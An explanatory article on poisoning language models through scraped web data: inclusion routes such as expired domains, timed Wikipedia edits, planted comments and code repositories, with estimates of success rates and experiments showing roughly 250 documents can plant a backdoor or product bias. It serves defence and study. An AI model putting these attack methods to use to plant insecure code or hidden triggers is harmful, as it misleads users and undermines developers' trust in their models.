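# Poisoning of language models trained on scraped web data: planted insecure code, planted brand preference, and detection

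## How scraped web pages become training data, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker writes examples and gets them into the training set, and the system learns from them during ordinary training. The attacker needs no access to the system's code or servers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on text scraped from the public web, where anyone can publish pages or add text to other people's pages through comments, forums and wikis. An attacker might want the model to write code with a security hole, or to favour one brand over its rivals.

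Poisoning is older than language models. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added one crafted image to the 100 used to train a classifier of handwritten digits, which raised its error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Attacks outside the laboratory followed. The American standards institute NIST (2025) lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, and spammers' attempts to retrain Gmail's filter with millions of emails. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 crafted examples to the 67,439 from which a model learned to label film reviews. The model then labelled negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. The attack worked on all 100 test sentences when the planted examples contained the film's title, and on 49 when they did not. The team also made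 a small text-generating model disparage the iPhone. Later work moved to pretraining, when a model is trained on most of its text.

A hypothetical company has downloaded an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) and wants it to give better programming help and shopping advice. It scrapes one million pages of programming tutorials and product reviews, about one billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and continues training the model on them. At a minute a page, one employee would need about eight working years to read them all, so the company has to reason about pages it can't read. It needs to work out who could have written on those pages, how much of what they wrote will reach the model, and how many planted pages would be enough to change the model's behavior. It also needs to know what planted insecure code or a planted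 brand preference would look like compared with the bad code and opinions that any model picks up, whether later training would remove it, and which checks are worth paying for.

### From web page to training document

Suppose one of the million pages is a tutorial on storing passwords, with a few reader comments underneath. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the page's HTML. Instead of crawling the web themselves, many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Common Crawl saves a page without running its scripts, so its copy lacks advertisements that load later. Comments are usually part of the HTML, so Common Crawl saves them too.

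Text extraction then strips the menus, footers and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to build training sets, found that two dedicated extractors each raised the resulting model's benchmark average by at least 2.5 points over the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. For a defender, the important effect of extraction is that the plain text no longer shows which words came from the tutorial's author and which came from strangers in the comments.

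Filters then remove most of the crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filtering that reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion. The filters dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. The language filter accounts for much of this kind of loss. In *FineWeb2* (2025), only about 40% of crawled documents passed the test for English.

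Deduplication, the removal of copies, cut the Olmo pool to 9.7 billion documents. The developers first removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents. They then removed near-copies using MinHash, which computes a compact fingerprint from a document's short word sequences and compares fingerprints instead of whole texts. They kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, so if somebody alters a sentence on an old page, the altered version stays. Finally, they cut long passages that recur across documents. Other teams deduplicate in a different order or on a different scale. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes removing exact copies first, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applying a blocklist, which left 39.1 billion. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-copies only within each of 96 snapshots, so a page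 that stays online for years can enter the data several times.

The last step is to score each page for quality. The Olmo classifier learned to distinguish a sample of ordinary web text from clear explanations and chatbot conversations, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful answer, not that its advice is right. A carefully written tutorial with one dangerous line may score very well, and high-scoring pages can be repeated in the training data. In one Olmo example, the developers discard the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such filters score whole documents and were not designed to find hostile text. They also found that planted comments rarely get through on any single page.

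### How repeated text becomes a tendency

In training, the model reads a document token by token, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a loss,

loss = −log p(actual token | all the tokens before it),

which is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability (0.69 at one half) and large when it did not (4.6 at one in a hundred). It then nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. After billions of such nudges the model's forecasts roughly follow the frequencies in its training text, context by context. When it answers a question, it uses the same forecasts to choose its words.

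That is why the associations in planted pages matter more than the pages' share of the whole dataset. If 40 of the company's pages recommend a coffee grinder for beginners, and 10 of them recommend make A, a model that simply counted would recommend A 25% of the time. Adding 30 planted pages that all recommend A would raise the figure to 40 out of 70, or 57%, although the planted pages are only 0.003% of the million. A real network doesn't count pages this way. It blends evidence from similar contexts, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. But the planted pages only have to outweigh other pages on the same subject. For a rare string of characters, there are no other pages to outweigh, which may be part of why a small number of documents can attach a behaviour to one.

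The same thing can happen by accident. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s, where a scanning error joined words from neighbouring columns. The term appeared in new papers decades later, probably through a mistranslation from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When given snippets of the original articles, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 did not. Snoswell et al. think Common Crawl is the most likely source of the term in the training data.

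### What "fine-tuned on scraped data" can mean

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of mostly scraped text. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining trains an existing model in the same way on new text, often from a narrower field. The company's billion tokens would be about a six-thousandth of the Olmo total. Post-training is all the later training that turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant or agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which uses example prompts paired with the desired answers; preference training, which uses comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

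"Fine-tuned on scraped data" can refer to two quite different procedures. The company may train the model on whole tutorials and reviews, which is continued pretraining, or it may split forum threads into questions and accepted answers and train the model to produce the answers, which is supervised fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, the effect of a planted passage has to carry over from web page prose to a chatbot's answers, and any later post-training may weaken it. In supervised fine-tuning, the planted answer is a direct example of the behaviour the company is teaching. The data set is also usually much smaller, so each planted example makes up more of it.

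Researchers disagree about which stage is easier to attack. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning the "arguably more accessible" target. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, accept that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks, but think getting that access is less practical because developers often check the data by hand. That protection is lost if a company scrapes its questions and answers from the web without checking them. Experiments have shown that both stages are vulnerable. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted behaviour in models they trained from scratch, in a half-trained model whose pretraining they resumed, and in a finished chat model that they fine-tuned.

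### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | A text that someone places where it may enter training data and writes to change what the model learns | A tutorial that deliberately teaches an unsafe way to store passwords |
| Inclusion probability | The chance that text an attacker tries to place on a page ends up in the final training set | One success in 1,000 attempted comments: 0.1% |
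| Poison count | The absolute number of poisoned documents in the training set | 250 pages |
| Poisoning rate | The poisoned share of the training set, in tokens or in documents | 250 of one million pages: 0.025% of documents |
| Trigger | An input feature, such as a string, a file path or a coding style, that switches planted behaviour on | A particular folder name |
| Backdoor | Planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present | Safe database code everywhere except in that folder |
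| Untriggered bias | A planted preference or belief that shows whenever the subject comes up | The same grinder for everyone who asks about grinders |
| Attack success rate | The share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears | Unsafe code on 30 of 100 prompts, one sample each: 30% |
| Clean baseline | The same model, trained in the same way without the poison | A second training run without the suspect pages |

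A poisoning rate means little without its unit, because the same documents can be a different share of pages than of tokens. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250 documents would be 0.025% of the company's pages but 0.042% of its tokens. The same 250 were 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in those experiments.

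An attack success rate depends on how many samples the tester draws per prompt. If a model writes unsafe code in 5% of its answers to a prompt, a tester who draws ten samples and counts the prompt as a success when any of them is unsafe will, on average, report 40%. The rate also needs to be compared with that of an unpoisoned model, since ordinary models also write unsafe code and recommend some brands more than others.

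The meaning of "trigger" has shifted. Wallace and colleagues use it for the name of the product they attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues later list a planted product preference as an attack with no trigger. The later usage is more useful to defenders because it separates a product bias, which appears whenever a tester or customer asks about the product, from a backdoor, which can stay hidden through any number of tests that don't include its trigger.

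### What poisoning is not

In early February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. These products search the web while they answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system fetches documents that match the question, appends them to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. A day is far too short for a page to pass through a crawl, a filter pipeline and a training run, although the Schneier on Security post about the stunt is titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). By 25 February a reader of that post had quoted the chatbot Grok's description of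 Germain's article as "deliberately fake", presumably because an explanation of the stunt was also online by then.

NIST distinguishes attacks in which the attacker controls training data from those in which the attacker controls documents the model takes in at runtime. Attacks through retrieved documents can do serious damage without any training. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) planted code samples in a library that coding assistants consult before answering. The generated code contained the weakness they had chosen in 80 to 93% of cases, depending on the model, although the models were unchanged. An operator can keep a bad page out of the next answer by blocking it, but a preference learned in training remains after the page is gone. The operator can usually tell which kind of attack it faces by switching search off and asking again.

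The second source of confusion is bad data that nobody planted. The microscopy phrase is one example, but the many honest tutorials that teach outdated security practices matter more to the company. These tutorials may have the same effect on the model as an attacker's pages, but the investigation is different because there is no attacker whose other pages need to be found.

Web pages can also be written to influence chatbots without having that effect. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project found that the Pravda network, some 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. If so, its pages would meet the definition of poisoned documents. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025)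 found little evidence of such manipulation. They attributed the chatbots' references to these sites to a lack of other sources on the subjects concerned.

Ordinary marketing is the hardest material to distinguish from poisoning. Suppose a maker of coffee grinders publishes 300 pages, each comparing its grinder with a different competing one. Its staff write the pages for shoppers and believe what they write, and every page favors the company's own grinder. These pages are not poisoned, because nobody wrote them to change what a language model learns. Yet by the same arithmetic as for the 40 pages above, they could tilt a language model trained on them further than a small attack would. They would count as poisoned if the company posted the same text under the names of invented independent reviewers on pages shoppers were unlikely to visit, since that would suggest the text was meant for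 crawlers.

The company can act without first determining the firm's motives. If the 300 pages share a template, removing near-copies may catch many of them; *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash excels at finding templated pages and search-engine filler repeated across sites. If the staff wrote each page separately, removing near-copies will not catch many of them, and the company would do better to limit how many pages any one seller contributes on its own products. That limit makes sense whether or not the pages are sincere. Evidence of intent would also justify dropping the source altogether and searching the rest of the million pages for others by the same firm.

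## Who can put text into a scraped training set, and how much gets through

The coffee grinder maker with 300 pages can get text into the company's data most easily, because it publishes on its own site. Anyone else has to take over an abandoned site or add text to a page they don't own. Researchers have estimated how often some of these methods get text into a training set, mostly without planting anything on the real web.

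### Owning a site

A site owner writes the whole page, decides how long it stays online, and has no moderator to get past. The page can still miss the training set if crawlers don't visit it or can't read it, or if the filters drop it.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for propaganda sites and reported the results in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Some of the sites belonged to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that redistribute state media under other names. Common Crawl had visited many Glassbridge sites but saved their pages without the articles, because the sites load articles with scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run. It did save the paid press releases on the same sites, which are plain HTML. Its collection from the Pravda network's English-language site grew from 37 pages in November 2024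 to about 40,000 a year later, partly because the site gives crawlers a list of its pages.

This is the easiest route for the company to watch. It knows the address of every page it scraped, so it can count the pages from each domain and have someone look at the domains that supplied the most. The count will not show whether one owner holds many domains.

### Buying expired domains

If the holder of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register the name, and every old link to the site then leads to the new owner's content. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how this affects datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. If a domain has changed hands since the list was compiled, the new owner can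 serve different images from the ones the compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

They examined ten such datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. From two data centres, they looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets had the highest shares. Not every expired domain is for sale, so the team also checked registrars' offers and prices. Someone who bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or of COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for 60 dollars a year.

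New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M was released while the team was writing its paper, and on that day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year compiling it, and some of the domains they collected first had expired before the release.

An attacker who buys an expired domain on a dataset's list of image URLs can only poison copies that people download afterwards. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test of how often such downloads happen. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message and logged who made it. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the examples, was enough to make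 the resulting image classifier mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned LAION-400M or a smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, in this way. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

Text datasets are less exposed to attacks that use expired domains, because many of them store the text itself rather than links to it. Buying a domain today doesn't change an old Common Crawl snapshot, but the buyer can put new pages on the domain and wait for the next crawl. The company would be exposed if it collected pages from a years-old list of links to recommended tutorials. If 0.71% of those links were on expired domains, as in LAION-400M, about 7,000 of every million would lead to domains with no owner or a new one.

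### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Training sets usually take Wikipedia text from dumps, the complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation makes of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, rather than from the live site. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but a false sentence that is in an article when the copying program reaches it stays in that dump even if an editor removes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to exploit this. They used public records to estimate how often it would succeed, without editing Wikipedia.

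Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore forecast when it will reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this dump + (time of the article's copy in the last dump − start of the last dump).

Wikimedia does not publish when it copied each article, so the term in brackets is an estimate, accurate to 27 minutes on average. Using it to predict the next dump adds about 30 minutes of error, so an attacker could expect to come within an hour of the right moment.

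In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of the edits that editors reverted had stayed up for more than an hour.

A planted edit fails if it comes after the copy, or if an editor reverts it before the copy. For each article, the team computed

chance of success = (chance that the edit survives until the latest possible copying time) × (1 if the edit precedes the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0),

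averaged this over all articles, and chose the lead time that gave the best average. The result was 6.5%. It is much lower than 32% because the team settled every doubt about the timing against the attacker.

The 6.5% is the success rate of a single edit, and it would equal the poisoned share of Wikipedia only if somebody edited every article. To get 250 altered articles into one dump, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits within a day, and Carlini and colleagues expect that rate limits and bans would stop a large-scale attack. But their survival times come only from edits that somebody noticed and reverted, and a plausible false sentence in a little-read article might stay up long enough to enter the dump without careful timing.

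Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because they take less time to copy, which makes the moment of copying easier to predict. The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

How much this matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the training set, which has fallen steeply. The English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a dataset that developers used widely a few years later. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues. The Dolma 3 figure counts documents rather than words, and Wikipedia articles may be longer than the average web page. But even if they were ten times as long, they would make up less than 1% of the text in Dolma 3.

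The company scrapes tutorials and reviews, so it doesn't use a Wikipedia dump itself. But the developers of the model it downloaded probably used one, and anything an attacker planted in that dump came with the model.

### Posting comments on other people's pages

Most of a modern training set comes from ordinary web pages, and many of these let strangers write on them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a finished training set, with a method they call HALFLIFE. It splits the inclusion probability into three factors, each conditional on the ones before:

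P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for traces of comment software and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor that the Olmo developers use, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they applied the Olmo filters one after another. The table shows what would happen to a million pages like those in Common Crawl if an attacker commented on every page that has a comment section.

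| Step | Share that passes | Pages with a planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

If the company's pages resembled Common Crawl, about 24,000 of its million could carry planted comments before filtering and about 1,300 after. The resemblance is probably not very close. If the company's pages are all in English, the language filter would remove nothing, and about 3,300 planted comments would remain. Tutorials and product reviews may also have comment sections far more often than the average page. For every 10% of the company's pages that accept comments, about 72,000 pages could carry a planted one before filtering.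 The company can replace the 3.4% with its own figure by searching its saved pages for the same comment software.

Filtering lowers the number of poisoned pages but may leave their share of the dataset unchanged. If the filters kept 5.5% of pages with comments and 5.5% of pages without them, the company's million pages would shrink to 55,000. The 1,300 planted comments would then be on 2.4% of the remaining documents, the same share as before filtering. Graf and colleagues describe 0.13% as about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. The possible share of pages with planted comments would be larger if measured against the finished dataset.

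#### How many attempts an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. With a 0.13% chance of success per random page, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into a training set. Most attempts would fail because the page takes no comments. An attacker who starts from a list of pages that do take comments has about a 4% chance per page (0.719 × 0.055) and needs only about 6,300 attempts, which software can make.

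Neither figure measures how likely the company is to receive those documents. A Common Crawl snapshot has roughly 2 billion pages. If the company's million pages were a random draw from one snapshot, and an attacker had spread 250 successful comments evenly over the whole snapshot, the company would have about one chance in eight of receiving even one of them. An attacker who comments on well-known programming tutorials and grinder reviews is a greater danger than one who comments all over the web, because the company went looking for those pages.

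The wording of a planted comment seems to have little effect on whether it gets through the filters. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. The likely reason is that a short comment hardly changes the score of a whole page.

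#### How far to trust the estimate

Graf and colleagues posted comments only on copies of WordPress running on their own machines, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their readers. WordPress was the most common comment platform in their sample. With its default settings, the comments went through without an account and appeared in the extracted text. A live site may have a spam filter or a moderator that can't be detected from a saved page, so 3.4% probably overstates the share of pages that would accept a planted comment.

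The study's breakdown by platform also suggests that less text would get through. Only about 23% of the comment pages it lists accept posts without an account, though this figure is rough because the breakdown lists more comment pages than the total number of pages the study reports scanning. Taken at face value, the figure would lower the inclusion probability to 0.03%, raise the number of random attempts for 250 documents to about 820,000, and reduce the company's 1,300 pages to about 300. An attacker willing to register accounts could recover some of the difference.

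The other two factors come from the Olmo 3 pipeline alone. A developer who uses a stricter extractor or strips comments before extraction would get a lower figure. The study found that removing duplicate documents made no difference, but it apparently didn't test removing passages that recur across documents. That step could remove an attacker's text if the attacker posts the same text everywhere and it is long enough.

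#### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues added four kinds of it to pages that had already passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used 257 to 310 documents for each kind.

Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and answers that repeat the question word for word in 1.0%. Other documents each paired a trigger string with an answer to a harmful request. The trigger survived in 6.7% of these, but the content of the answer in 70.0%. Claims that one company or product is better than a similar one survived in 65.3%.

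Rewriting a paragraph keeps its meaning but removes its oddities, so it should protect the company fairly well against a backdoor triggered by a strange string, but poorly against a planted preference for a coffee grinder. The experiment did not include insecure code. A model that rewrites a tutorial might fix a dangerous line, or it might copy the line and improve the explanation around it.

### Why adverts fail

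Graf and colleagues found that buying adverts that networks place automatically doesn't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, even though the adverts can appear on thousands of pages without the attacker dealing with their owners. The network chooses an advert only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, so Common Crawl's copy contains an empty slot. The team found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages.

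Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held an iframe, a separate document that the browser seals off from the surrounding page, and the advert's text stayed inside it. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but it was all stray program code or topics that Google suggests when it has no advert to show, rather than text from an advertiser.

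The team left out advertising that publishers put into their own pages, such as sponsored articles and affiliate links, which is common on review sites. A crawler collects a paid review as ordinary text, so the company should expect it to get through as easily as an honest one.

### Publishing code repositories

Anyone with a free account can publish a repository (a folder of program files with its history) on a hosting site such as GitHub. Developers of coding models train on large collections of public repositories. The attacker controls the whole document, as on a website they own, and does not need moderators to miss anything.

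The 0.13% figure does not apply to this route. HALFLIFE measures comment sections and the filters used on web prose, while code datasets have their own selection rules, which may depend on licence, file type or number of copies. A defender would have to estimate separately how much gets through each of these steps, as Graf and colleagues did for comments.

The company is exposed to this route even if it never downloads a repository, because tutorials quote code from repositories. Suppose an attacker publishes a small library for storing passwords, with a weakness in its example code, and twenty tutorial writers copy the example in good faith. The company then has twenty pages with the same flaw. Checking who runs those sites would turn up nothing, because the writers are honest, but searching the million pages for the repeated lines of code might reveal the flaw.

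### What campaigns have done to live search

People are already trying to poison AI systems through the web, but most of the visible results so far have come from live search rather than training.

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum, write false stories for AI systems to pick up. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search answers repeated one of these stories, that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice-president bit him. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the forum's coordinated posts and the system's muddling of its sources. By August the forum had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

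As with the hot-dog article, there was too little time for DuckDuckGo's language model to have learned the story in training, although the AdNews article describes the model as having absorbed it. The posts date the death to 7 June, and Dellinger was reporting the false answer on 25 June. The false answer has since disappeared, as one would expect of a search result. Crawlers can still access the posts. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because it is "clearly satire".

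Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, directly targets AI training. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive faulty data. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) relays a project member's account that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's stated aim is to damage AI models in general, so it does not promote a particular product or security hole. It is unclear how many site owners have joined and whether AI companies can easily filter out the data. No effect on a trained model is known. The company is a likely victim because it collects programming pages, but its crawler will not reach the linked data if it fetches only the pages on a fixed list and ignores the links in them.

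The Pravda network is much larger. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network from their training data. The paper cites counts of more than 190 websites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, which would be about 10,000 articles a day. Pulse Z, a news site, quotes figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that are lower for 2024, at about 6,000 a day, but later rise to as many as 23,000.

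Estimates of the network's effect differ even more. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Separately, 34 answers (8%) referred to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

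Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions asked. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, did not publish the full set, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, nearly all references to Pravda sites came in answers to questions about details that hardly anyone else had covered. That test used only 13 questions, so 5% is not a reliable figure for chatbots in general, but the pattern supports their view that the chatbots lacked other sources.

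Both audits tested chatbots connected to web search, so neither can show that a model learned anything from the network in training. The network could also reach training sets indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the lab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, which users of X attach to misleading posts. If a Wikipedia sentence relies on a Pravda article, the article's claim enters the dumps as Wikipedia text.

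### Evidence from trained models

The Digital Forensic Research Lab tested whether propaganda had entered the training data of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training or web search. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. They could not test the Pravda network this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl are available to developers who train on the archive, but nobody has yet shown that the network's text changed a model.

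The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab correctly concludes that presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee presence in a model's training data, but the test can't show which pages Meta dropped. Models tend to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so the Doppelgänger pages may have been included but not repeated often enough for the model to reproduce them verbatim.

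A model that can continue an RT article has very probably trained on it or on a copy of it, but the completion test did not examine whether the model would repeat the claim about laboratories to someone who asked an ordinary question. A preference for one grinder could matter to the company even if the model never reproduced a sentence from the pages that planted it.

The best evidence that a powerful publisher can shift a trained model's answers comes from research on state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies and concludes that government control of the press already affects models through their training data. In two of the studies, commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. This difference alone doesn't show that state media is the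 cause, since censorship also shapes what private citizens write in Chinese. Evidence for the link to training data has to come from the rest of the paper, which includes tests of whether models have memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated those tests and found that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often than those in the paper.

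A determined publisher has the most influence over training data where little other text exists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up a substantial share of all web data in several languages with little text online, as much as 17.8% for Uyghur. Similarly, if few people have reviewed an obscure coffee grinder, its maker's own pages could be most of what the company's crawler finds. State newspapers written for human readers are not poisoned documents, and neither are the grinder maker's sincere pages.

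## How many planted documents are enough

A defender can measure poisoning as a poisoning rate (the share of training data that is poisoned) or a poison count (the number of poisoned documents), and the choice changes who seems to be at risk. If the rate matters, clean data dilutes the poison, and an attacker with a few hundred pages threatens only developers with small training sets. If the count matters, adding clean data doesn't help, and the developers with the largest training sets are the most exposed because they collect from the most places and are most likely to pick up those pages.

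Earlier work on pretraining mostly assumed that poisoned documents made up a set share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of it. Souly and colleagues challenged this assumption in October 2025 by using 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table shows that total as a share of the training tokens for each model size and for the company, and how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the tokens.

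| Training run | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |
| The company's continued pretraining | 1 billion | 0.042% | 600 |

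Few attackers could get 154,800 documents into a training set. Many could write 250.

### The pretraining experiments

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They trained all four sizes in the table on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 randomly scattered poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each combination.

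Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model right after pretraining. They had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step.

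At every model size, 250 planted documents raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200 by the end of training. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size.

The threshold therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and 250 is the smallest number tested that worked. Charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, narrow the range a little. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models started to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after 150 to 250.

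Larger models also trained on more clean text, so two opposite effects might have cancelled out in the comparison across sizes. More clean text could weaken the poison, while a larger model could learn more from each example. In extra runs at a fixed size, the team gave the 600-million-parameter model four times as much clean text. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution had little effect, at least over that fourfold range.

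### Scattered and bunched poison

Planted documents can also appear bunched together or spread out, and early or late in training. To test whether this matters, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. They planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

They first varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. They then separately varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every training step, every second step or every fifth). Frequency made little difference to the number of poisoned documents the attack needed, but the attack needed more of them when they made up a larger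 share of each poisoned batch.

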